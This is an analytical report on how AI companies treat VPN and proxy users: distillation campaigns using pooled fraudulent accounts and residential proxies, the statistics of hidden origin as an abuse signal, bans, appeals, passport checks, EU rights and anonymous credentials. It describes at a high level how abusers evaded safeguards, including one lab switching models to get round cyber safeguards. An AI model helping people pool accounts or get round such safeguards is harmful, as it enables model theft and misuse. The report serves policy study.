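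That was in February, and in September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more campaigns, some of them much larger. Some of the account figures below cover only part of a campaign.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period of the exchange count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
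| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections so it seems to come from ordinary households. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

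Moonshot's accounts show why a provider might want to look beyond the text of requests. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. If it spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts, each account sent fewer than six a day. The requests came from real people with real tasks, so neither the wording nor the volume would have made a single account look odd. Anthropic had to link the accounts to each other, and internet addresses are one of the few things that can reveal such links. In the February cases, Anthropic combined addresses with other technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at synchronized times.

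In biology, too, the text of a request can fail to reveal the user's intent. A customer of one reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus. The account had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that safe access will require information about the account and the institution behind it.

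Suspicion about where traffic comes from can also protect honest customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking for unfamiliar networks, as some services do at login, might have exposed them sooner without treating every VPN user as a suspect.

Google's evidence is similar but less detailed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked groups that pool accounts from several AI companies and try to automate sign-ups. It recommends that providers look for network data associated with account-pooling services. But some copying involves no false location. Google also found a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract Gemini's reasoning, and TechInformed reports that Google defines this kind of copying as an abuse of legitimate access.

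OpenAI's cases are weaker evidence about hidden connections, because users' requests mattered more than how they connected. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI banned a user "possibly using a VPN to access our services from China" who asked for help planning a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that wrote posts against American data centres in the voices of invented Americans. These users hid their origin from readers but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. OpenAI says only that they "likely" originated in China, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a scam network "apparently" in Cambodia. A company may therefore not know where a user is even after an investigation.

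### The missing half of the evidence

These investigations start with abusive accounts, so they can show that many abusers hide their origin. To judge how useful a hidden origin is as a sign of abuse, a provider also needs to know the share of honest customers who hide theirs. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives that number, and OpenAI's case studies of banned accounts can't supply it.

A hidden origin also predicts abuse partly by definition if a company counts evading its regional restrictions as abuse. Using Claude from an unsupported country breaches Anthropic's rules. In May 2026 Anthropic banned several accounts whose owners were studying toxins, and gave evasion of its regional restrictions as the reason.

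Many of these users may be harmless in every other respect. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some could also have served military purposes. Qian (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Oxford, found that the customers of proxy services include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. These findings don't cover honest VPN users in supported countries, who break no rule.

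### What a hidden origin is worth

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Sixty percent of the abusive accounts and 20% of the honest ones hide their origin.

| | Abusive accounts | Honest accounts | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden origin | 600 | 199,800 | 0.30% |
| Visible origin | 400 | 799,200 | 0.05% |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.10% |

A hidden origin triples the odds of abuse, but only from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the company banned everyone who hid their origin, it would remove 600 abusers and 199,800 honest customers, or 333 honest customers for each abuser.

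The company could instead use a hidden origin to decide which accounts to examine more closely, much as Anthropic uses a low-compute probe to decide which exchanges to send to a larger classifier. Suppose a second check catches 90% of the abusers it examines and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest accounts. Running it only on accounts with hidden origins would catch 540 abusers and flag about 200 honest people, a precision of 73%. Running it on every account would catch 900 abusers but flag about 1,000 honest people, and precision would fall to 47%.

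Users who hide their origin face the same 1 in 1,000 risk of being wrongly flagged whether the company checks only them or everyone. The narrower rule looks unfair because all 200 people it wrongly flags are in this group, but checking everyone would equalize the risk only by flagging 800 more honest people. The narrower rule is harder to defend if the check itself is a burden, for example if a stranger reads the conversations or the user has to show a passport.

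A hidden origin can also determine whether an account is suspended when other evidence is already strong. Suppose half of abusive accounts, but only 1 in 2,000 honest ones, send nearly identical prompts in step with other accounts. If this behaviour is unrelated to hiding, accounts that show it have a 75% chance of being abusive when their origin is hidden and a 33% chance when it is visible. A company that suspends accounts when the chance of abuse exceeds 70% would suspend only those with hidden origins, although both groups behaved the same way.

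That calculation holds only if the two signs are independent. Students who run the same assignment through a university VPN would show both. If 60% of the honest accounts with matching prompts also hid their origin, the chance of abuse would be 50% for both hidden and visible accounts, and the hidden origin would add nothing. A provider that still treated the signs as independent would overestimate the chance of abuse among the people it was most likely to misjudge.

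### How abusers adapt

The 60% in the example won't stay fixed once abusers learn that a company distrusts hidden origins. They can move to residential proxies, stolen accounts or bought identities, while many honest people will keep using ordinary VPNs that any detector can recognise. If only 10% of abusive accounts still had a detectably hidden origin, the accounts the company distrusts would have a 0.05% chance of being abusive, compared with 0.11% for the rest.

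Research on bots suggests that much of this adaptation has already happened. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 services that sell fake website visits, so they knew all 507,080 requests came from bots. Two commercial detectors caught 55% and 47% of them. Lists of bad addresses had only about 16% coverage, and many requests from listed addresses also got past the detectors.

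About 83% of the requests came from networks, such as cloud services, on public lists of suspicious networks. Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that the detectors don't rely on those lists because real users share the same networks. If so, the companies that make the detectors let some bots through to avoid blocking real users.

The researchers had more success looking for contradictions between the details a browser gives about itself. Their rules cut the number of bots that got past the two detectors by 48% and 45%, and they report no false positives with most privacy tools. Such contradictions may therefore distinguish bots from careful people better than addresses do. But the rules also flagged about 3% of real users' traffic. At that rate, the invented AI service would wrongly flag more than 30 honest accounts for every abuser it had, so these flags, too, would be better used to prompt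 a closer look than to justify a ban. The bots in the study were faking visits for advertising money in 2023, whereas a person misusing a chatbot would have no need to forge browser details.

AI agents that browse the web make IP addresses even less informative. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that agents running on a person's own computer use that person's reputable address, while some cloud-based agents connect through American residential proxies. It concludes that this "effectively reduces the relevance of IP addresses alone".

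Residential proxies also involve people who never chose to hide anything. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that more than 550 threat groups used one network, IPIDEA, in one week of January. In July, Google and the FBI acted against another network, NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. Many were smart TVs and streaming boxes whose owners didn't know that strangers' traffic was passing through them. Google warns that these households' own traffic can be flagged or blocked.

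The harm could spread well beyond the infected homes. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) reports 33 million NetNut addresses in the network's last 30 days. Internet providers regularly reassign addresses, so a household could inherit one from a neighbour with an infected television. An AI provider that kept all 33 million on a blocklist would probably turn away many people with no connection to NetNut.

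### The argument from cost

Defenders of these controls reply that the controls don't have to be impossible to evade, because fewer people will attempt evasion if it takes more money and effort. The takedowns test this claim, and the early results are modest. A researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that NetNut had gained significant popularity after Google acted against IPIDEA, and Google says damaged networks buy capacity from their rivals.

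Layer3 Intel found that 79% of the addresses seen on NetNut in its last two days reappeared on other proxy networks within two weeks, compared with 86% when it ran the same analysis for early June, before the takedown. The company estimates that the takedown removed about a million addresses beyond normal turnover, or roughly 3% of those NetNut had used in its last month.

Small obstacles can still slow automated searches. Layer3 Intel says that Google Search has started showing CAPTCHAs to known residential proxy addresses, but only when the browser has no cookies or history. SerpApi, a business that collects Google results automatically, used to respond in about two seconds and now has spells of 10 to 30 seconds, which Layer3 Intel attributes to the CAPTCHAs. SerpApi's success rate was still 99.6%. A CAPTCHA is much gentler than a ban, but people who regularly clear their cookies could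 also see one if their address is a known proxy, which may be through no fault of their own.

Higher costs should deter some abusers much more than others. If a replacement account cost $5, a spammer who earned $3 from each account before losing it would give up. A lab that needed 5,000 accounts would pay $25,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Distrust of hidden origins may therefore deter small-time abuse more than the campaigns that best justify it.

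Evasion is cheap for many buyers. Qian reports that proxy services sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, partly by sharing out discounted or fraudulently obtained accounts and perhaps by selling records of their customers' conversations. But buyers may not get the model they paid for, so a lab that trained on the answers might be copying the wrong one. In an audit of 17 proxy services that Qian cites, what was sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model.

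Qian argues that each new control has created a profitable market in getting around it. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects the market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban, and thinks action against particular companies is more promising. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction by trying to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This also seems better for honest VPN users, who also hide where they connect from but don't belong to the network.

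The attacker's location seems to have mattered little in the clearest case of an attacker giving up. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt until Zhipu abandoned it. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards restrict what the model will help with, and they also apply to customers who hide nothing.

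## Account bans, appeals and identity checks

A user who is wrongly banned can switch to another company's model, as Zhipu's staff did, but may lose years of conversations and unfinished work. To get them back, the user has to work out what the first company thinks happened and persuade it otherwise.

### Notice and reasons

OpenAI does not promise to explain why it closed an account. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it "may" notify the user of its reasons. The user can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds. It warns that people who misuse the complaints process may face further action.

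The notices that users have published give a broad category at most. The recruiter who pasted job applicants' work histories into ChatGPT learned only that the problem was "Cyber Abuse". Anthropic told a Claude user in Georgia that its systems had detected "a large number of signals associated with your account" and that staff had reviewed them. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that the letter didn't identify the signals or any rule he had broken.

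A notice like that is hard to appeal effectively. The recruiter could at least guess that the applicants' hacking experience had triggered the classifier. Someone told only that their account shows "signals" can't tell whether to explain a VPN, a borrowed laptop or last week's question about malware. Companies have a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would also show the operator of a fake-account network what to change next time.

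### How appeals go

OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Several people on its forum doubt that anyone read their appeals. The recruiter received a standard refusal that ruled out any further appeal. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, someone who ran a small bot for writing video scripts says their appeal was refused within seconds. A user in the thread *Account Deactivated* got an automated rejection, then a support reply suggesting another appeal. In another thread titled *Account Deactivated*, a user quotes a reply upholding OpenAI's decision "to issue a warning", although the company had closed the account.

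These posts contain only the users' side, and people whose appeals went smoothly have little reason to post. A refusal within seconds is fairly good evidence that software handled the appeal, but a person may still have reviewed the original ban, and the ban may have been correct. The reply about a warning is stronger evidence of a mistake because, if the user quoted it accurately, OpenAI applied the wrong penalty, whatever the user had done.

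Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
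| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

According to reports from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), the success rate of appeals barely changed during 2025 and then roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned more honest people in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The totals fit either explanation. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

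No one appealed about 11 million of the account bans Anthropic issued in early 2026. If 1% of those accounts belonged to honest people, that would be 110,000 wrongful bans, more than two and a half times the number Anthropic overturned. The true share could be far lower, since many of the accounts may be fake.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI does publish figures on its moderation in the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI groups these figures by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction, and counts warnings as suspensions of service. The number of suspensions therefore doesn't show how many people lost access. Neither company's published categories separate people who use a VPN, or withhold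 other information, from people who don't.

### Anthropic's identity checks

Some flagged users now also face an identity check. Anthropic introduced these checks in April 2026, and Persona, a San Francisco company, runs them. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July lets Anthropic require proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances" but doesn't specify them. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions.

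In TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson referred reporters to a post by Thariq Shihipar, who works there. Shihipar described the change as an update to the appeals process for a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The spokesperson wouldn't say how many users were in that subset.

For most flagged users, an identity check is better than an immediate ban because honest people can keep their accounts. But Anthropic's policy allows wider use of the checks than Shihipar's description suggests, including for creating and administering accounts, preventing fraud and investigating security problems. Anthropic tells users they may see a verification prompt when they open certain features or during routine checks, so someone who hasn't been flagged could face one.

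Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the ID and the selfie. When TechCrunch asked when the data would be deleted, the spokesperson didn't immediately answer. The US government can demand information stored on Persona's servers, so how long the data is kept matters to anyone who fears that government. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the policy also covers templates of a user's facial geometry, which state privacy laws may treat as biometric data.

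Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is. Its contracts also let its partners use it to prevent fraud, which may be sensible but goes beyond that promise.

Anthropic accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card from most countries. It refuses:

- scans, photocopies and screenshots
- digital licences on a phone
- temporary paper documents
- expired or damaged documents
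- student cards, employee badges and bank cards

Users get several attempts at the identity check. Anthropic says that a clearer photo or a different government ID resolves most failures, and users who still can't pass can request help through a form.

### Bans after a Russian passport

A user who passes the photo check can still lose the account. In October 2026, people complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they showed a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Another user could still export his conversations, but his appeal failed.

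Anthropic had not commented when Meduza reported the complaints on 29 October, so it had not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Its published rules restrict the countries where people can use Claude but don't mention citizenship.

The timing suggests that the passport played some part, since users in several countries described the same sequence, but it may have been only the last of several suspicious signs. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why it asked these people for ID. Anyone who passed with a Russian passport also had no reason to complain. Some users with Chinese passports did pass, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either.

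If Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives, it will misjudge emigrants. Suppose 1,000 flagged users show Russian passports. Of these, 700 live in Russia and hide it with a VPN, and 300 live in supported countries. Anthropic can't tell the two groups apart by their passports. Banning all 1,000 would enforce the regional rule against 700 people and wrongly punish the other 300.

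A local document could distinguish many of the 300. Meduza reports that the bans also affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere, so a permit might help. Anthropic also accepts driving licences, so the man in New Zealand might have done better with a local one, if he had one and knew that the choice mattered.

In June, Anthropic listed four reasons it might ban someone after verification, including creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. By August, its help page gave only one example: repeated violations of its policies or terms. A person deciding whether to upload a passport therefore had less information about what in it might count against them.

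### Checks before access

Companies also use identity checks to decide who can do sensitive work with fewer refusals. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of its Daybreak set of security products. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, as well as their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A careful hobbyist who raises no suspicion could therefore be rejected for having too little effect on wider cybersecurity.

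The programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only businesses can normally get Red. The tier makes a large difference on newer models.

| Model | Individual with Blue | Organisation with Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
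| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An independent security researcher who gives OpenAI proof of identity can still face the same refusals on its newest models as someone who gave none, because the researcher doesn't belong to an approved organisation.

To use GPT-6 Cyber, an approved organisation must also complete a security setup and connect from internet addresses on an agreed list. A company VPN with a fixed address could meet the address requirement, but users could not hide their network origin with Tor or a commercial VPN that keeps changing addresses.

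Access for biology research works similarly. OpenAI says that eligible researchers at approved organisations may be able to apply for trusted access, and Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program. Whenever it verifies an organisation, Anthropic generally asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant's government ID. A retired virologist or an amateur working alone may have the ID but no organisation to verify.

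OpenAI also predicts ChatGPT users' ages, and adults it mistakes for minors must prove their age through an identity check. OpenAI may deactivate an account if its owner doesn't complete a required identity or age check. Customers in Italy have 60 days, after which OpenAI disables the account until they finish. A new or rarely used account presumably gives the system less information, so people who limit their history could be mistaken for minors more often, but this is an inference rather than a measured result.

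### Who cannot pass

Some people lack the right document. A refugee may have only a temporary paper permit, an exile may have an expired passport that the embassy won't renew, and someone else may carry a driving licence only on a phone. People may also lack the right equipment. In June a computer with a webcam was enough for Anthropic's check, but by August the company was asking in its instructions for a phone with a camera.

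Others, such as a reporter with a pseudonymous account, have a valid passport but can't safely use it. An activist may not want Persona to hold a record that a government can demand. Persona's reputation may also put people off. TechCrunch reports that Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks and quickly dropped it after users objected.

As more honest users pass the identity check, those who decline it will look more suspicious. The same happens to honest people who can't prove their purpose when most others prove theirs.

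### The evidence that VPNs cause bans

In forum posts, users of Google's and OpenAI's services have blamed their bans on VPNs or changing internet addresses. A Claude user who lost access while travelling in the United States also wondered whether a VPN was responsible. Another user replied that the cause might be several accounts on one device or a temporary email address. These explanations are all guesses by people outside the companies.

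Some banned users would blame their VPN in posts even if VPNs made no difference. Suppose 30% of honest customers use a VPN and a company wrongly bans 1,000 honest people at random. About 300 of them would be VPN users who could blame the VPN. The posts would be evidence of a real effect only if VPN users made up clearly more than 30% of the people wrongly banned. People who have used a VPN for years without trouble rarely post about it.

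Unrelated faults can also cause a wave of bans. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, a reposted news article from around June 2026, reports that OpenAI blamed a bug for wrongly suspending accounts. If that is accurate, an affected VPN user could easily have assumed that the VPN caused the suspension.

The companies' own rules are better evidence. OpenAI lists logins from unexpected locations among its warning signs, and Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported countries. Meduza mentions reports from early October that people who used a VPN to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions had lost access, but those people had broken a rule. For someone in a supported country, a VPN plausibly raises the risk of a wrongful ban, but nobody has published a measurement.

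Anthropic could start by using its own records to compare the share of the 42,000 overturned bans that involved VPN users with the share of customers in good standing who use VPNs. This would miss people who never appealed, who may include many of the most privacy-conscious users, especially if an appeal requires a passport.

### Rights in the European Union

People in the EU may have a legal right to contest an automated account ban. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

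Courts and regulators have applied this right to lost accounts, but mainly where people depended on them for income. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for Uber drivers who challenged automated decisions. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the decisions, but according to Fountain Court Chambers, the court found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* adds that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

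The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that Uber said it would appeal.

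A person banned from a chatbot would have to show that the loss was similarly serious. A freelance programmer who can't deliver work without the account has a much better case than someone who used it for recipes. The person would also have to show that no human made a real decision. OpenAI and Anthropic say that staff review flags, so the case would depend heavily on what the reviewers see and how often they disagree with the software. If an appeal was rejected within seconds, that might raise doubts about whether a person reviewed it, but it wouldn't prove that the original decision was automated.

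The GDPR also gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, regardless of how serious the loss was. In 2024 a Dutch court ordered X, formerly Twitter, to give a user his data after it restricted his account, or pay €4,000 a day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* reports that an appeal court ordered extensive access in April 2026. A banned ChatGPT or Claude user could make a similar request, which might reveal whether an address or a device had counted against them. But a company that doubts the requester's identity can ask for proof, so a pseudonymous user may face the same obstacle again.

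The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services in the EU, gives users a more specific right to reasons. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it suspends an account because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes hosting services as services that store information users provide, at those users' request.

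Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores prompts so that users can continue and revisit conversations. It also stores custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can share. Other scholars cited in the paper argue that the user hardly provides the text, since the model produces it. That objection is persuasive for the answers but weaker for prompts and uploaded files, which come from the user.

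Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 may not cover the bans that matter most to people who hide their network origin. The article refers to information the user provided, which fits the recruiter's ban because it concerned text he had supplied. A ban based on a changing IP address or an unfamiliar device instead concerns how someone connected. A lawyer could argue that a false location is also information the user provided, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

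OpenAI's EU report covers ChatGPT as a whole and says that users can challenge certain decisions through an internal complaint process. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), by contrast, says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the act.

Even a clear legal duty doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, has filed a complaint arguing that YouTube's standard notices cite only the law or the platform's terms, so users can't challenge a decision. Independent review can help. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that the Appeals Centre Europe sided with users in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. At the time, the centre covered six social networks but no chatbots.

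On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* says OpenAI must comply by January 2027. The designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT owes banned users reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), because lawyers disagree about whether search engines are hosting services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the status of the chat function itself remains open.

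Researchers may benefit sooner than individual users. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to judge how well the company limits them. If regulators count wrongful bans among these risks, researchers could ask OpenAI how often it reverses bans on people who connect through a VPN.

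## Proving good standing without revealing identity

Data on how often OpenAI wrongly bans VPN users wouldn't help a reporter who can't safely upload a passport to recover an account. The company may only need to know that it hasn't banned the reporter before, or that the reporter isn't running a thousand other accounts. An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves facts like these without revealing who holds it.

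### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass began as a way to spare Tor users from CAPTCHAs. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Pass*, describe the original version, which works like this:

1. A person solves a CAPTCHA from Cloudflare.
2. Their browser picks some random numbers to serve as tokens and blinds (disguises) each one with another random number.
3. Cloudflare, as the issuer, signs the blinded numbers with a secret key and returns them.
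4. The browser removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on each original number.
5. When another site would show a CAPTCHA, the browser sends a token instead. The server checks the signature, checks that nobody has used the token before, and lets the person in.

The original version used elliptic curves, but the algebra is easier to follow with RSA, which the most widely deployed version now uses. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its secret key is 7. Every result below is the remainder after dividing by 33. The browser picks 5 as its token and 2 as its blinding number.

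| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Browser blinds the token | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Issuer signs | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Browser removes the blinding | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 |
| Service checks the signature | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The check gives back the token, 5, so the signature is valid. The method works because raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 returns the original number. For a token m and a blinding number r, the issuer therefore computes

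(m × r³)⁷ = m⁷ × r

and dividing by r leaves m⁷, which is the issuer's signature on m.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the service sees 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't link the two pairs, because a token of 8 with a blinding number of 14 would also have produced the issuer's 7. Every usable token has some blinding number that produces 7. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, because anyone can work out the secret key from a number as small as 33.

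A dishonest issuer could still sign each person's tokens with a different key and recognise them later. Privacy Pass prevents this by making the issuer prove that it signed the whole batch with one publicly announced key. Anonymity also depends on how many people hold tokens signed with the same key. If only five people have received tokens since the last change of key, a token narrows its holder down to those five. Tokens don't hide the holder's internet address, so Tor users still need Tor to hide theirs.

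### Fewer CAPTCHAs for Tor users

In November 2017, when the browser extension came out, Cloudflare was challenging 17% of requests from Tor, compared with 1.04% of all requests. An honest user who solved one CAPTCHA received 30 tokens and could use them to skip up to 30 later CAPTCHAs. Tokens also unlocked files such as style sheets, which a site might place behind a CAPTCHA that the visitor never saw and so couldn't solve.

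At the peak, Tor users redeemed about 200 tokens a second. That shows people used the system, but Davidson and colleagues don't report how many CAPTCHAs users faced before and after installing it. They expected total challenges to fall by much less than a factor of 30, because many went to programs that never tried to solve them.

Use has since grown greatly. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), its network handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' addresses. Mozilla (2026) reports that Chrome uses the protocol for its address-hiding service, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches.

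In these later systems, different organisations can check users, sign tokens and accept them. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, call the checker an attester and the signer an issuer. The service trusts the issuer, the issuer trusts the attester, and the user trusts the attester with whatever the check reveals. They warn against using checks that identify people, such as an account login, when one company fills all three roles. An outside attester would be safer for the reporter, because an AI company that inspected the passport, signed the tokens and ran the chatbot might be able to link the passport to the chats by their timing or internet address.

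### Credentials with a limit

Ordinary tokens are hard to revoke. If someone receives 100 tokens and starts an attack with the first two, the other 98 remain valid. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes two kinds of credential that could support private rate limiting, which lets a service limit each user's requests without identifying anyone.

With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), a user contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of proofs that nobody can link to each other. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar object a "token dispenser". In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 uses, about 70 times faster than signing 1,000 elliptic-curve tokens. But the server took longer to check each use, so its total computing time for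 1,000 requests was about 0.74 seconds with ARC, compared with 0.16 seconds with the tokens.

An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) holds a balance that the service can change but can't see. The user proves that the balance is high enough by showing that they can write it as a sum of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, without revealing which of those numbers they used. After each request, the service returns a new credential with an updated balance. It can ban a user by not returning one.

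Cloudflare has proposed a system in which an AI company would vouch for its users when their AI agents visit websites. A website could then limit one agent that is malicious or makes too many requests, without blocking every customer of that company. In Cloudflare's published demonstration, a credential allows three views of a pizza menu. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a similar system. Both would protect websites from an AI company's users, but the same cryptography could protect the AI company itself.

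Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome and others have begun outlining a broader design called PACT (Private Access Control Tokens). A VPN provider could vouch that someone has a paid subscription, and a website could then limit that subscriber instead of everyone at the shared IP address. The website wouldn't learn which of its trusted organisations had vouched for them. This would help VPN users directly, but PACT still needs detailed specifications and a security analysis.

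### One credential per person

A limit on each credential does little if an abuser can collect hundreds of them. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that an issuer gives to each person only once. For example, a state could offer one to everybody with a tax number. The holder can prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

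The holder has a different pseudonym at each service and keeps it on every visit. If a service bans the pseudonym, the holder can't use that credential to register there again. Even if the services and the issuer compare records, they can't connect one person's pseudonyms. The limit applies per issuer, though, so someone with credentials from three issuers could return twice after a ban.

| Credential | What it proves | Who must be trusted | Use so far |
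|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass token | The holder passed a check | The attester and the issuer | Skipping CAPTCHAs, address-hiding services, private search |
| ARC or ACT | The holder has uses or credit left | The issuer, which in current versions shares a secret key with the service | Demonstrations |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person who has no other credential from this issuer | The issuer, to check each person properly | Mostly a proposal, though British Columbia has a related "Person Credential" |

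Anonymous credentials can also prove facts such as age or where someone lives, which could help with two of the identity checks that AI companies now run. An adult whom ChatGPT mistook for a minor could prove their age without revealing anything else, and a Russian living in New Zealand could prove residence there without showing a Russian passport. Adler and colleagues recommend that governments and others decide where services should accept a personhood credential in place of an ID.

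### Use by AI services

Mozilla reports that Apple uses Privacy Pass to admit people to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, without linking their activity to their identity. A Privacy Pass token shows that someone is entitled to use the service, but not whether their request is harmful.

Two smaller projects act as intermediaries between users and AI companies. *LLM-Tor* users buy credits, receive blind-signed tokens and spend them over Tor, and the project forwards their prompts to a model. According to its documentation, *oa chat* gives each session a new short-lived key, so neither the project nor the AI company can link sessions to each other or to a person. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for identity documents or company details instead in their own verification programmes.

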